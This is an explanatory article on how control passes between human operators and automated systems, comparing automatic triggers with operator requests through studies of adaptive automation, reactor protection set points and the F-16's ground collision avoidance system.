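# Transfer of control between people and autonomous systems: automatic triggers and operator requests

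## What a transfer of control is and what can start one

A transfer of control is a change in whether a person or a machine decides and acts on a task that both can perform. For example, drivers switch cruise control on and off, and pilots give the route to the autopilot and later take it back. Some transfers start with an operator request, where the operator is the person who runs or supervises the system. Others start with an automatic trigger, a measured condition that starts a transfer without a request.

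If a car can stop by itself only after the driver presses a button, that ability does not help a driver who has not braked for a stopping car. The driver has no reason to press the button until they notice the car ahead, and by then they could press the brake pedal just as quickly.

A car can also act on measurements of the distance to the car ahead, how fast that distance is shrinking, and whether the driver has touched the brake. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) analysed such a design in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*. The computer first classifies the traffic situation as safe or unsafe. If the situation is unsafe and the driver is not braking, the computer either gives a warning or applies emergency braking. Otherwise it does not intervene. Only the emergency braking transfers control. After a warning, the driver still has to stop the car, and some drivers will not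 respond in time. The computer can also misclassify the situation and brake when the road is clear.

The driver's failure to brake may have several causes, which researchers usually describe in terms of situation awareness, a person's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Inagaki and Sheridan use the engineer Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. A distracted driver may miss the brake lights. Another may see them but think the driver ahead is only tapping the brakes, and a third may understand that the car is stopping but misjudge how soon the gap will close. The distance and brake-pedal readings are the same in all three cases. Even a driver with complete situation awareness can run out of time to brake.

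### The five parts of a transfer protocol

The rules for a transfer form a protocol with five parts: what the system measures, which rule triggers the transfer, who receives control, how the switch happens, and how control returns.

In the braking case, the system measures the traffic and then the driver's use of the brake. Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. In that case, the computer first monitors the driver, for instance by detecting more frequent glances at the side mirror, and only then checks the next lane.

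The rule determines from the measurements whether to transfer control. Inagaki (2003) writes such rules in if-then form in *Adaptive Automation*. For example, if a critical event occurs, the automation receives a given function, and if the operator's estimated workload falls below a set value, the operator gets the function back. Once the rules are written, a computer can in principle transfer control without the operator's help.

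A transfer may cover the whole task or only part of it. Automatic emergency braking, for example, leaves the steering with the driver. Inagaki distinguishes trading control, in which the person and the machine take turns being responsible for a function, from sharing control, in which both work on it at the same time. Power steering is an example of sharing, because the motor adds force to the driver's own.

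Control may switch immediately or after a warning. Inagaki describes a ground collision avoidance system for combat aircraft that first gives the pilot a "pull-up" warning. If the pilot pulls up aggressively, the computer does nothing further, but if the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and flies the avoidance manoeuvre.

Designers have tended to neglect the return of control. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, point out that a system needs criteria for how long a change should last and when it should end, and that earlier work dealt mostly with how it begins. They mention aviation accidents that followed unanticipated autopilot disengagement. A careless rule for returning control can also cause rapid switching. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, give the example of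 an operator whose performance crosses a single threshold every few seconds, so the automation changes just as often. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off.

### Machine takeover and handover

A machine takeover is a transfer of control from a person to a machine that the person did not request, while a handover is a transfer from a machine to a person. They need separate treatment because they fail in different ways.

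When a machine takes over from a person, it is ready at once, and most of the risk lies in the decision to take over. The machine may fail to take over when it should (a missed trigger), or take over when it doesn't need to (a false trigger), as when a car brakes hard on a clear road and the car behind runs into it. It may also conflict with a person who is still trying to act. In the lane-change case, Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish "hard" protection, which ignores the driver's steering for a while, from "soft" protection, which stiffens the wheel but lets the driver override it by pushing harder.

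A handover can fail even when the trigger is right, because the person may not be ready. In the braking case, for example, the distraction that justifies a machine takeover would make a handover to the same driver dangerous. The human takeover time is the time a person needs to resume control after a handover request. It must fit within the time budget, which is the time between detecting a problem and the last moment at which action still helps. If nobody takes control, the system needs a fallback, a safe action it performs on its own.

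O'Hara and Higgins describe an automatic handover to the operators in General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Its control system for normal operations has manual, semi-automated and automatic levels, and the operators choose among them. The system switches to manual by itself when it detects an abnormal condition or a major change in the plant, such as a turbine trip or a reactor scram (an emergency shutdown). This design is defensible for a system that handles normal operations and has no authority to change safety equipment, but it returns the work to the operators just when the plant has become harder to understand.

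### Adaptable and adaptive automation

Automation is adaptable if only the operator changes its level, and adaptive if the system can change the level by itself. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a US Army review, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) add static automation, in which the division of tasks stays the same regardless of workload or performance. They count an ordinary autopilot as static, even though a pilot can switch it on and off. Switching it on is still a transfer of control at the operator's request.

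Some researchers do not separate the two terms. Feigh and colleagues discuss both kinds of system together, and O'Hara and Higgins call both "adaptive", treating the operator's command as one more trigger. Readers therefore have to check who made the changes in a given experiment. For example, O'Hara and Higgins review a study by Shaw and colleagues as adaptive automation, but the students in it, who controlled three unmanned aircraft, chose every change of level themselves.

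The "level" in these definitions comes from a scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 to describe how much of the deciding and acting the machine does. In the ten-step version that Inagaki reproduces, the computer offers no help at level 1 and suggests a single action at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it ignores the person. In Inagaki's view, the person has final authority only up to level 5, and he places the ground collision avoidance system at level 6.

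The scale is convenient, but one number may not describe a system, because gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out can each have a different level. Feigh and colleagues add that levels do not describe changes in responsibility or authority. An operator may remain responsible for an outcome after the machine has taken over the work, and then also has to monitor the machine.

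### From adaptive aiding to a list of triggers

Designers traditionally divided work between people and machines once, during design, often using Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what each does better. Adaptive allocation, which can reassign tasks during operation, came out of a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois in 1974. According to Inagaki's history, the investigators found that a pilot and a computer could each choose a reasonable course of action and still conflict. William Rouse, who worked on the problem there, asked why a task should always be assigned to the same one when either could do it acceptably.

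Later writers credit the proposal to Rouse (1976), *Adaptive Allocation of Decision Making Responsibility between Supervisor and Computer*. In the same year, Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976) gave it a mathematical form in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*. They treated the pilot and the computer as two imperfect servers facing one queue of tasks, and asked when the computer should switch on or off. A policy from queueing theory uses two thresholds, M and a smaller number m. The server starts work when more than M tasks are waiting and stops when the number falls to m or below. The gap between M and m is an early case of hysteresis, and it helps because each switch carries a penalty. In one analysis they reviewed, the best policy was either to stop the server only when the queue was empty (m = 0) or never to stop it.

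In *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations* (1979), Chu and Rouse proposed using the computer as a backup that takes on responsibility when the person's workload becomes excessive and gives it up when the workload is acceptable again. By 1988 Rouse was calling the idea adaptive aiding. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, De Greef and Arciszewski quote his definition that automation operates "only at those points in time when human performance needs support". Rouse also argued that an overloaded operator may have little capacity left to ask for help.

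Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a report for the US Navy, described four ways a system could tell when to transfer control: detecting critical events, measuring the pilot's mental workload, recording physiological signals, and modelling the pilot's performance. A system could also combine these methods. The researchers acknowledged that design guidelines rested mostly on "armchair" analysis and past experience.

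Feigh and colleagues later sorted triggers into five categories by where the information comes from: operator, system, environment, task or mission, and time or place. O'Hara and Higgins reduced the earlier lists to six classes suited to nuclear plants, and the table below uses these classes.

| What starts the transfer | Example | Parasuraman and colleagues | Feigh and colleagues | O'Hara and Higgins |
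|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator command | A pilot engages the autopilot | Not in the list | Operator-based (operator initiated) | Operator commanded |
| System state | A plant control system goes to manual after a turbine trip | No separate class | System-based; task- and mission-based | System state |
| External event | An enemy aircraft comes within a specified range | Critical-event logic | Environment-based; spatiotemporal | Event based |
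| Operator performance | An operator's score at detecting changes falls below a set value | Workload measurement, when task performance is the measure; performance models | Operator-based (operator measurement) | Operator performance |
| Operator physiology or other state | Electrical activity in the brain indicates high workload | Physiological assessment; workload measurement | Operator-based (operator measurement) | Operator functional state |
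| Combination | The car ahead brakes hard and the driver does not | Hybrid methods | No separate class, though systems often use several triggers together | Hybrid |

The categories do not always match exactly. Feigh and colleagues class an aircraft's distance from its point of descent as a spatiotemporal trigger, which corresponds to an event in O'Hara and Higgins's scheme, but it could equally count as a state of the system. The table has no separate row for performance models because, as O'Hara and Higgins reason, a model is a way to estimate another trigger, such as the operator's state.

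O'Hara and Higgins also give operator performance as a category in the 1992 list, where the original has mental workload. Parasuraman and colleagues said explicitly that the system should adapt to workload, and that performance is only one way to gauge it. The difference matters in practice because a skilled pilot can keep performance high for some time through great effort, and a trigger based on performance alone would not fire until that effort failed.

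Combinations are common in practice. De Greef and Arciszewski describe a naval trigger with the same structure as the braking rule. A ship's crew has to identify every aircraft and vessel nearby, and the machine intervenes if one is still unidentified when it crosses a set distance, called the "identification safety range".

### What makes a trigger objective

Engineers often describe automatic triggers as objective, meaning that instruments can measure the condition and that somebody fixed it in advance. An example is a specified distance in metres combined with no pressure on the brake pedal. "The driver seems overwhelmed" qualifies only if someone first decides which measurement to use as a proxy for being overwhelmed and what reading is too high.

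An objective trigger can still be a bad one, because people choose what to measure and where to set the threshold, and those choices determine which mistakes they risk. A braking system that waits for more data will misread the traffic less often, but it leaves less time to stop. Designers now make the judgement that a driver would have made in the last seconds before a crash, and they have time to test and argue about it.

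The Aegis naval combat system, as Parasuraman and colleagues describe it, has the same arrangement. Before combat, the ship's commander sets a body of rules, called doctrine, that is kept small so that the commander can understand what it will do. In one mode, the operator does everything. In a second, an event such as an enemy aircraft at a specified range starts missile preparation, but the operator still presses the fire button. In the third, the system activates the ship's defences without operator action, for cases where a person would be too slow. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that the rules might interact in unforeseen ways and that they took no account of how busy the operator was.

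For cars, regulators make part of the choice. The US rule *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) requires both forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles. Officials set the requirements to cover intervention at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the road safety agency proposed in November 2026 to move the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Safety groups have objected to the delay.

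Moving the judgement earlier also has a drawback, because a trigger can use only the measurements that its designers thought to include. O'Hara and Higgins mention plant operators who know that a piece of equipment is about to come back from maintenance, when the automation may not have that information. An operator deciding on the spot can take it into account.

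## Transfer at the operator's request, and how it holds up under stress

An operator who knows that a pump is about to return from maintenance can use that knowledge only by requesting a transfer, which is itself a small task. The operator has to notice that something needs to change, judge that the machine would do better, find the control, and use it. The request fails if any step fails, and because the steps happen in sequence, their times add up.

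### How each step can fail

An incapacitated operator, such as a pilot who loses consciousness in a tight turn, notices nothing. More often the operator is awake but attending to something else. Stress tends to narrow attention to whatever seems most urgent, so a person steering one of three drones by hand may not see the other two drift off their routes. Operators also have to monitor their own performance, and someone who is doing badly because of overload has little attention left for that.

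Operators can judge badly because they are overconfident or like to keep hold of a task. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues cite work from the 1990s by Lee, Moray and Riley in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. In that work, operators overwhelmingly preferred manual control even when they could automate the task. This preference is sometimes reasonable, since an operator may have good reason to distrust a particular machine.

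Turning on the autopilot in early Predator drones reportedly took 22 keystrokes. A pilot can learn such a sequence, but each extra keystroke is another chance to make a mistake, and a pilot who stops partway has to remember their place.

Requesting a transfer adds work when the operator has the least capacity for it. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022), a US review of research on people working with AI, reports that operators can become too busy to change the level of automation themselves. Some faults also develop too fast for an operator to request a transfer. For this reason, *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Le Blanc and Oxstrand, 2014) recommends automatic triggers for time-critical events, citing experiments by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh on simulated severe accidents.

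### The argument against relying on requests

Rouse's remark that an overloaded operator may have little capacity left to ask for help is one version of a more general argument. It has three premises:

1. A request requires the operator to notice, judge and act in time.
2. A transfer is often necessary because the operator is no longer noticing, judging or acting well enough.
3. Whatever has weakened the operator's work on the task also weakens their ability to ask for help with it.

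If all three are true, requests will tend to be missing, late or mistaken in the cases where a transfer matters most.

The argument concerns only missed transfers. It doesn't establish that an automatic trigger would do better, because a trigger can also fire at the wrong time or not at all. The word "often" in the second premise also matters, since many transfers have nothing to do with a failing operator. For example, a pilot who engages the autopilot for a long cruise is usually unimpaired.

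The third premise is the best suited to experiments, because it is a matter of degree. An unconscious operator can neither fly nor request a transfer. Noise or a heavy workload may impair flying but barely affect the ability to request a transfer, if requesting is much easier than flying. For example, an operator can be too busy to steer three drones but still have a second to press a button.

### What it costs to choose

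Bailey and colleagues measured the burden on operators of having to request a transfer of control. Students did three tasks at once, modelled on a pilot's work: they kept a drifting circle on cross hairs with a joystick, held two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons by switching pumps on and off, and watched four gauges for faults that the automation had failed to correct. After 20 minutes of practice, each student completed three 15-minute trials.

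Half the students could press the space bar, as often as they liked, to give the tracking task to the computer for 10 seconds. Each of the others was "yoked" to a student in the first group and received the same switches at the same times, but could not control them. The analysis covered 36 of the 40 students.

Both members of a pair got the same help on the same schedule, so the difference between the groups shows the effect of choosing. The students who chose made larger errors with the fuel tanks, averaging a deviation score of 183 against 128 for their partners. They also rated their workload higher, at 73.5 on a 100-point scale against 60.5. The groups did not differ significantly in tracking, gauge monitoring or situation awareness.

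Any benefit the choosers gained from timing their own requests was not enough to make up for the effort of deciding, even though their yoked partners received help at moments that suited someone else.

Students who pressed the button more often also tracked worse and reported more workload. Bailey and colleagues treat this as another harmful effect of having to decide, but struggling with the task could equally have led students to press the button more. They had told the students to use it when they felt their performance slipping, so those who struggled most had the most reason to press it.

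The design also made requesting automation unusually laborious, because five minutes of automated tracking would have taken 30 presses. Most students automated the tracking only about 7% of the time, although some reached 40%. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that longer periods of automation, or periods whose length the operator sets, might have worked better.

The 10-second figure came from a companion experiment in which the students' brain activity, recorded by electroencephalogram (EEG), switched the tracking job. Only workload differed between the EEG group and the button group, at 58.6 against 73.5. Both experiments also had yoked groups, whose switches followed another person's. Students yoked to the EEG group reported 63.3, which was not significantly different from the EEG group, and those yoked to the button group reported 60.5. Because all three groups without a button reported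 similar workload, the result is better evidence that requesting a switch adds work than that the EEG picked good moments. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the EEG and button groups came from separate experiments.

Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, compared chosen and fixed levels of automation. Students had to pick out short lines on a screen and short tones in headphones from slightly longer ones, with help from a computer that was right 90% of the time. In the first experiment, 36 students chose among four levels of help and could change level whenever they wanted. In the second, 32 students worked at a level the researchers had fixed. The students with fixed levels were generally better at telling the short lines and tones from the longer ones.

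Thropp and colleagues suggest that attending to the options took effort, that students may not have recognised when they needed more help, and that some may have preferred a less effective way of working. These explanations match the failures of acting, noticing and judging. But the comparison is biased towards the fixed levels, because students who could choose were free to work without any help, and nobody in the second experiment was.

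The first experiment also contains evidence in favour of requests, because the students asked for more help as their load rose. They spent 41% of the time at the level where the machine did most of the work when they had both jobs to do at once, compared with 30% when they had only one.

Sauer, Nickel and Wastell used a simulated process plant to compare letting operators choose the level of automation with three fixed arrangements: manual control, advice on decisions, and operation by consent, in which the machine acts once the person approves. According to Le Blanc and Oxstrand's review, operator choice produced the worst performance in every situation except when the automation failed, when it roughly equalled operation by consent. The operators tended to choose low levels of automation, which held back performance while the automation was working.

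Letting operators choose how much information they receive may also bring little benefit. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people controlling uninhabited vehicles decide how much the automation revealed about its advice. The researchers found that people used the automation no more accurately than with a fixed setting.

Switching control at a busy moment causes some of the same problems whether the operator or the system starts the switch. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues in which students operated a simulated ground vehicle. When the task load was high, the changes made by adaptive automation worsened performance, probably because they distracted people who were already busy. With an automatic trigger, the operator doesn't have to decide when to switch but still has to adjust to the change.

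### Suggested and compulsory switches

A computer can also detect when a switch may be needed and suggest it, leaving the operator to decide and act. In an experiment summarised by Le Blanc and Oxstrand, Kaber and Riley (1999) had a computer monitor participants' performance on a secondary task to determine when the level of automation should change. In one condition the computer imposed the change, and in the other it suggested a change that participants could decline.

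Participants in both conditions did better than under manual control, but they did better still when the switch was compulsory. Those who could decline also did worse on the secondary task, which Kaber and Riley attributed to the work of evaluating each suggestion. This suggests that deciding whether to switch still burdens operators even when they no longer have to notice that a switch is needed.

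Clamann (2003) reached a different result in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a master's thesis that Kaber supervised. Forty novices performed a simulated air traffic control task while monitoring a gauge. The participants with automation completed one trial with suggested switches and one with compulsory switches. During the automated periods, they handled the traffic significantly better when the computer had suggested the switch.

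Clamann had expected suggestions to do the most harm where the automation took on analysis and decisions, but found no evidence of that. The benefit may arise because a person who has just accepted a switch knows it is coming and can prepare for it. The two results still conflict, so it remains unclear whether suggestions generally do more harm than good.

### Operators who asked for more help under noise

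The main stress in these experiments came from the tasks. Two experiments with AutoCAMS, a simulation of a highly automated process plant, added noise as a stressor.

In the larger study, 60 participants trained for four hours and then worked for another four, in both quiet and noisy conditions. All of them controlled the level of automation, but one group could change it freely, another received prompts, and a third had to make a choice. All three arrangements reduced the harm from noise, partly because operators chose higher levels of automation in noisy conditions.

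This is direct evidence against the third premise, at least for this kind of stress. Noise made the work harder, and the operators responded by asking for more help. Forced choice had a marginal advantage over the other two arrangements, which would make sense if noticing the need for help is one of the weaker steps. But every group made its own choices, so the experiment cannot show whether an automatic trigger would have protected performance better.

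The other experiment did include automatic triggers. Its 36 participants trained for three hours and then worked a four-hour session in quiet and noise. Some chose the level of automation themselves, while for others it changed in response either to events in the plant or to their own performance. None of the three arrangements produced clearly better performance than the others.

Operators who chose for themselves managed the plant more actively and reported more self-confidence. Those with the performance-based trigger reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups. With three small groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance, so the result does not prove that requests and triggers work equally well. But the findings are evidence against the idea that requests always add workload.

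Kidwell and colleagues (2012) also compared operator choice with a performance-based trigger, using students who supervised several simulated drones. O'Hara and Higgins report that operator choice improved performance and confidence but increased workload. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, an Air Force Research Laboratory report, describe a more modest gain, with students slightly better at a change-detection task when they set the level of automation but slightly slower at the image analysis task that the setting controlled. They suggest that setting the level may keep operators alert to unexpected events, though it adds some work.

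Although the students all had the same job, the levels they chose depended strongly on personality. Highly extraverted students chose the highest level, at which the machine acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted students chose a level at which it needed their consent to act.

In both the 36-person experiment and the Kidwell experiment, a performance-based trigger did worse than operator choice. The event-based trigger in the noise experiment did not produce the same fatigue and anxiety. Some of the evidence for operator requests may therefore reflect the weaknesses of performance-based triggers in particular.

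Calhoun made the case for adaptable automation in a 2021 review. According to the National Academies' summary of it, the few studies that compared adaptable with adaptive automation generally found that the adaptable kind improved workload, task performance and user preference. The other arguments for adaptable automation are that people can prepare for a change they have decided on, and that control over the level of automation can increase trust and situation awareness.

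The claim about workload is hard to reconcile with the results of Bailey and colleagues and of Kidwell and colleagues, who both found higher workload when operators had the choice. The effort a request takes probably explains part of the disagreement, since pressing a key every 10 seconds is much more work than choosing a level and leaving it there.

A system can also combine operator requests with an automatic trigger. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2013) in which students moved a simulated robot arm. In the combined condition, the students could ask for a change in the division of work, and the system could make one when performance changed, which the students could override. This generally led to better performance and lower workload than requests alone, the trigger alone or a fixed division of work. The students preferred requesting changes themselves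 to having the system start them, because they felt more in control and the automatic changes sometimes confused them.

### Delegating whole tasks

Operators need less effort to hand over work if each request covers more of it. A delegation interface lets the operator assign whole named tasks, often called plays, much as a supervisor would instruct staff. For example, a drone operator might ask for a search of an area and let the system plan the routes. The operator can specify some details or leave them all to the system. Perceptronics Solutions (2007), a contractor that reviewed such interfaces for uninhabited vehicles, stressed that the operator keeps control of when the automation changes. However, it found little research on people supervising these vehicles.

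Later studies of delegation have been encouraging. Le Blanc and Oxstrand concluded that only delegation and a trigger based on an EEG measure of engagement consistently improved performance in the laboratory, and they considered the EEG trigger too intrusive for a control room. In two of the delegation studies, participants sometimes had to return to fully manual control, but they performed better overall if they had high-level plays available. The National Academies cite evidence that plays reduce workload, including some from situations that the plays did not fit well.

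In one condition of the drone experiment by Shaw and colleagues, students could choose between manual control and automated "scripts". In another, they could also choose fully autonomous operation, subject to their approval of weapon launches. Students tracked more targets when they had more options. When the automation could not handle an event, they took manual control of the affected part and gave more of the remaining work to the machine. They did not deal with these events significantly better than students who had only manual control. O'Hara and Higgins point out that the experiment had no fixed-automation group, so the improvement in tracking may have come from the automation rather than from being able to choose it.

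Ruff and Calhoun report that 19 drone operators assessed a prototype delegation interface, with controls ranging from stick and throttle to spoken plays, and found it promising. In a separate small experiment, people used the stick and throttle to set out a drone's future path, typically in less than a minute. Compared with the estimated time needed to fly the same paths, this saved about 90% of the operator's attention. Spending a minute to set out a ten-minute path is worthwhile, but a minute is too long if the drone is about to hit something.

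Delegation therefore helps with overload that the operator expects. An operator who expects a busy fifteen minutes can assign the routine work beforehand, while they still have time to think. Delegation helps much less in a sudden emergency, or when the operator does not realise that the workload is about to rise.

### From the laboratory to an emergency

These participants were in no danger, and most were students with at most a few hours of training. Noise is a fairly mild stressor, and people who work in it for part of a four-hour session have plenty of time to notice it and adjust. A sudden failure may give the operator, who may be injured, only seconds to respond amid unfamiliar alarms. The noise experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to a long shift in poor conditions, but a weak guide to the first moments of an accident.

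Student participants could bias the results in either direction. An experienced operator may use a familiar control almost without thinking, which would reduce the burden that Bailey and colleagues measured. But experience can also make operators more confident, and they may then wait longer before requesting a transfer.

Laboratory studies also leave out many of the people the argument is about. Their participants are awake, sitting at the controls and expecting to use them. Bailey and colleagues excluded four students from each of their two experiments for not performing the tasks adequately. Such exclusions are ordinary practice, but operators who cannot cope are the most likely to need a transfer, and the published averages do not show whether those students asked for help.

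Aviation provides some field evidence on people who do not act in time. The National Academies note that the automatic ground collision avoidance system in US Air Force fighters is credited with saving several lives, although it may make pilots complacent. The system saves a life only when the pilot has failed to pull up in time, so even highly trained operators sometimes miss the last chance to act. These cases do not show how often pilots under pressure successfully ask for help, because a successful request seldom leads to an accident investigation.

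In the nuclear industry, by contrast, O'Hara and Higgins found that all systems with adjustable levels of automation changed level at the operator's command, and they did not expect other triggers in the near term. In the design that the reactor company NuScale showed them in 2016, for instance, automation runs the plant's start-up in stages, and the operators check the result of each stage before starting the next. Requests suit start-up well because it can wait for the operators to finish their checks.

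### Where the argument holds

A transfer at the operator's request requires somebody to decide and act. A prompt can help the operator notice the need for a change, and a play can move the request to a quieter moment, but neither removes this requirement. If the machine decided and acted instead, the transfer would have an automatic trigger.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the task. It holds for emergency braking when a driver has not seen the car ahead, and for a pilot who has lost consciousness, but not for a planned reactor start-up, where the operators hand over a stage of the work because the automation can do it well.

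The third premise holds completely for an incapacitated operator but only partly for an inattentive one, who may respond to a prompt. The evidence on overload is mixed. Operators working in noise chose more automation, and so did students who had two detection tasks at once, but the students with the 10-second button did worse than partners who had no choice. Requests seem to work under moderate stress when they take little effort, their effect lasts a while and they do not have to be made immediately. Severe and sudden stress is largely untested.

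Requests have two weaknesses without stress. Some operators choose too little automation because they prefer to do the work themselves. And even a calm, attentive operator will be too late if the time available is shorter than the time it takes to ask.

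## Triggers based on the machine and its surroundings

When a problem develops faster than an operator can ask for help, the system has to trigger the transfer using something it can measure. The easiest things to measure are the machine's condition and its surroundings, such as pressure, speed and distance from the ground. Triggers based on these measurements work even if the operator is unconscious. With a fixed limit, the system compares a reading with a number engineers chose in advance. With a predicted limit, it calculates where the machine's present path leads. A runtime monitor checks whether a simple backup controller could still rescue the system.

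### Fixed limits and reactor shutdown

A nuclear reactor's protection system continuously compares readings such as reactor power, coolant pressure and temperature with set points, the values at which it must act. If a reading passes its set point, the system shuts the reactor down without waiting for the operators. It usually acts only when several sensors show this, so that one faulty instrument does not cause a shutdown. In many pressurised water reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the protection system cuts the current or the power fails, the rods fall into the core under their own weight and stop the chain reaction.

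Engineers choose a set point by working backwards from the condition they have to avoid. Suppose their analysis shows that the fuel stays intact up to 118% of full power. The instruments might read 2 percentage points too low, and power might rise another 4 points before the rods reach the core. The set point can then be no higher than 112%. If power sometimes drifts up to 103% in normal operation, the engineers can choose a set point between 103% and 112%. A lower set point leaves more room for errors nobody allowed for, but it causes more needless shutdowns.

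A fixed limit is easy to test, and operators can learn it. Its main weakness is that it ignores the rate of change. Power that is steady at 111% is less worrying than power that is at 111% and climbing fast, but neither triggers a limit of 112%. Engineers therefore have to set the limit for the fastest rise they consider credible, which makes it too cautious for slower ones.

Some triggers depend on the limits of what the machine can do. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, discuss adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a chosen distance from the one ahead. In their example, its ordinary braking slows the car by at most 0.2 G, or about 2 metres per second every second, so it cannot keep the distance if the car ahead brakes at 0.4 G. The other car's deceleration then triggers an emergency alert, automatic emergency braking, or both.

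A trigger can also detect settings that are normal individually but make no sense together, which a limit on either setting would miss. In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, Inagaki (2005) describes a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots had extended the speed brakes, panels that add drag, to descend faster. When the ground proximity warning sounded, the pilot pulled up hard and applied full thrust but left the speed brakes out, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that the automation could have retracted them, because it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes at once.

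Other fixed limits are based on predictions made in advance. Before takeoff, the crew uses the aircraft's weight, the runway length and other factors to work out V1, the highest speed at which the pilot can start braking and still stop on the runway. The pilot should stop if an engine fails below V1 and continue the takeoff if it fails above V1. Close to V1, the pilot has only a second or two to recognise the failure and decide.

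Inagaki analyzed this decision mathematically and concluded that whether the pilot or the computer should make it depends partly on the aircraft's speed. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between these cases, the better choice depends on the situation.

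### Predicted limits

A fixed height limit would not work for a fighter aircraft. One flying level at 100 metres may be perfectly safe, while another diving through 400 metres may have three seconds left. A predicted limit uses the time left instead, and the system acts when

time to impact ≤ time the escape needs + margin.

The system calculates the time to impact by assuming that the aircraft continues on its present path. The margin covers errors in the measurements and the map. The system rechecks the inequality many times a second because both sides change as the aircraft moves.

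For example, an aircraft diving over flat ground at 250 metres per second (about 490 knots), on a path 30 degrees below the horizontal, loses 125 metres of height every second. If it is also banked, the escape starts with a roll to bring the wings level. A one-second roll would use 125 metres of height.

The aircraft then pulls up. A 5-g pull, less the effect of gravity, bends the path upwards at about 40 metres per second squared. The path is roughly a circular arc with a radius of 250² ÷ 40, or about 1,560 metres. Before it levels out, the aircraft loses 1,560 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 210 metres. The whole escape therefore needs about 335 metres of height, which the aircraft would lose in 2.7 seconds on its present path.

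The manoeuvre lasts more than four seconds, but the descent slows as the nose comes up, so using the full duration in the inequality would make the system act more than a second too early. The calculation must also account for the aircraft's attitude. With the wings already level, the same dive would need only 210 metres, or 1.7 seconds.

The table shows the effect different margins would have in the banked dive. The second-to-last column adds a map error that puts the ground 100 metres too low, and the last adds a pilot who is diving on purpose and plans to start the same recovery 3.5 seconds before impact.

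| Margin | Time to impact when the system acts | Height when it acts | Lowest height during the escape | Ground 100 m higher than mapped | Pilot plans to recover at 3.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 s | 335 m | 0 m | Crash | No intervention |
| 0.5 s | 3.2 s | 400 m | 60 m | Crash | No intervention |
| 1.0 s | 3.7 s | 460 m | 125 m | Clears by 25 m | Needless intervention |
| 1.5 s | 4.2 s | 520 m | 190 m | Clears by 90 m | Needless intervention |

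Covering the map error takes 0.8 seconds of margin (100 ÷ 125), and the pilot's plan allows at most 0.8 seconds (3.5 − 2.7). Only a margin of almost exactly 0.8 seconds would avoid both the crash and the needless intervention. With a map accurate to 25 metres, 0.2 seconds would cover the error, so the designer could choose any margin from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. More accurate data and a quicker escape can both improve safety and reduce needless interventions, whereas changing the margin improves one and worsens the other.

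If a person has to carry out the escape, the right-hand side of the inequality must also include their response time, so the system has to act much earlier. The enhanced ground proximity warning system used in airliners, for example, cannot fly the escape itself. Inagaki reports that it gives a caution 40 to 60 seconds before a potential conflict with terrain and a warning 20 to 30 seconds before. Such early alerts are practical in airliners because they seldom point at the ground. In the fighter's dive, a 20-second warning would sound at 2,500 metres, and a pilot practising attacks would hear it constantly.

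### The F-16's ground collision avoidance system

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies a predicted limit. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, a US Air Force account, says the system projects the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares it with an onboard digital terrain map. If a crash is likely and the pilot does not respond to a prompt, the system rolls the aircraft upright, starts a 5-g climb, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the developer's description, adds that the calculation accounts for the aircraft's performance, that the manoeuvre starts at the last instant, and that the pilot can override it.

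The Air Force gave the system three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft go out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in combat and keep close formation without setting it off.
3. Prevent collisions.

Collision prevention comes last among the requirements because the system runs throughout every flight but rarely has a crash to prevent. An unexpected 5-g climb could cause a collision in close formation, and pilots who met many needless climbs would have good reason to switch the system off. The second requirement keeps the margin in the inequality small, so the map and the prediction have to be accurate.

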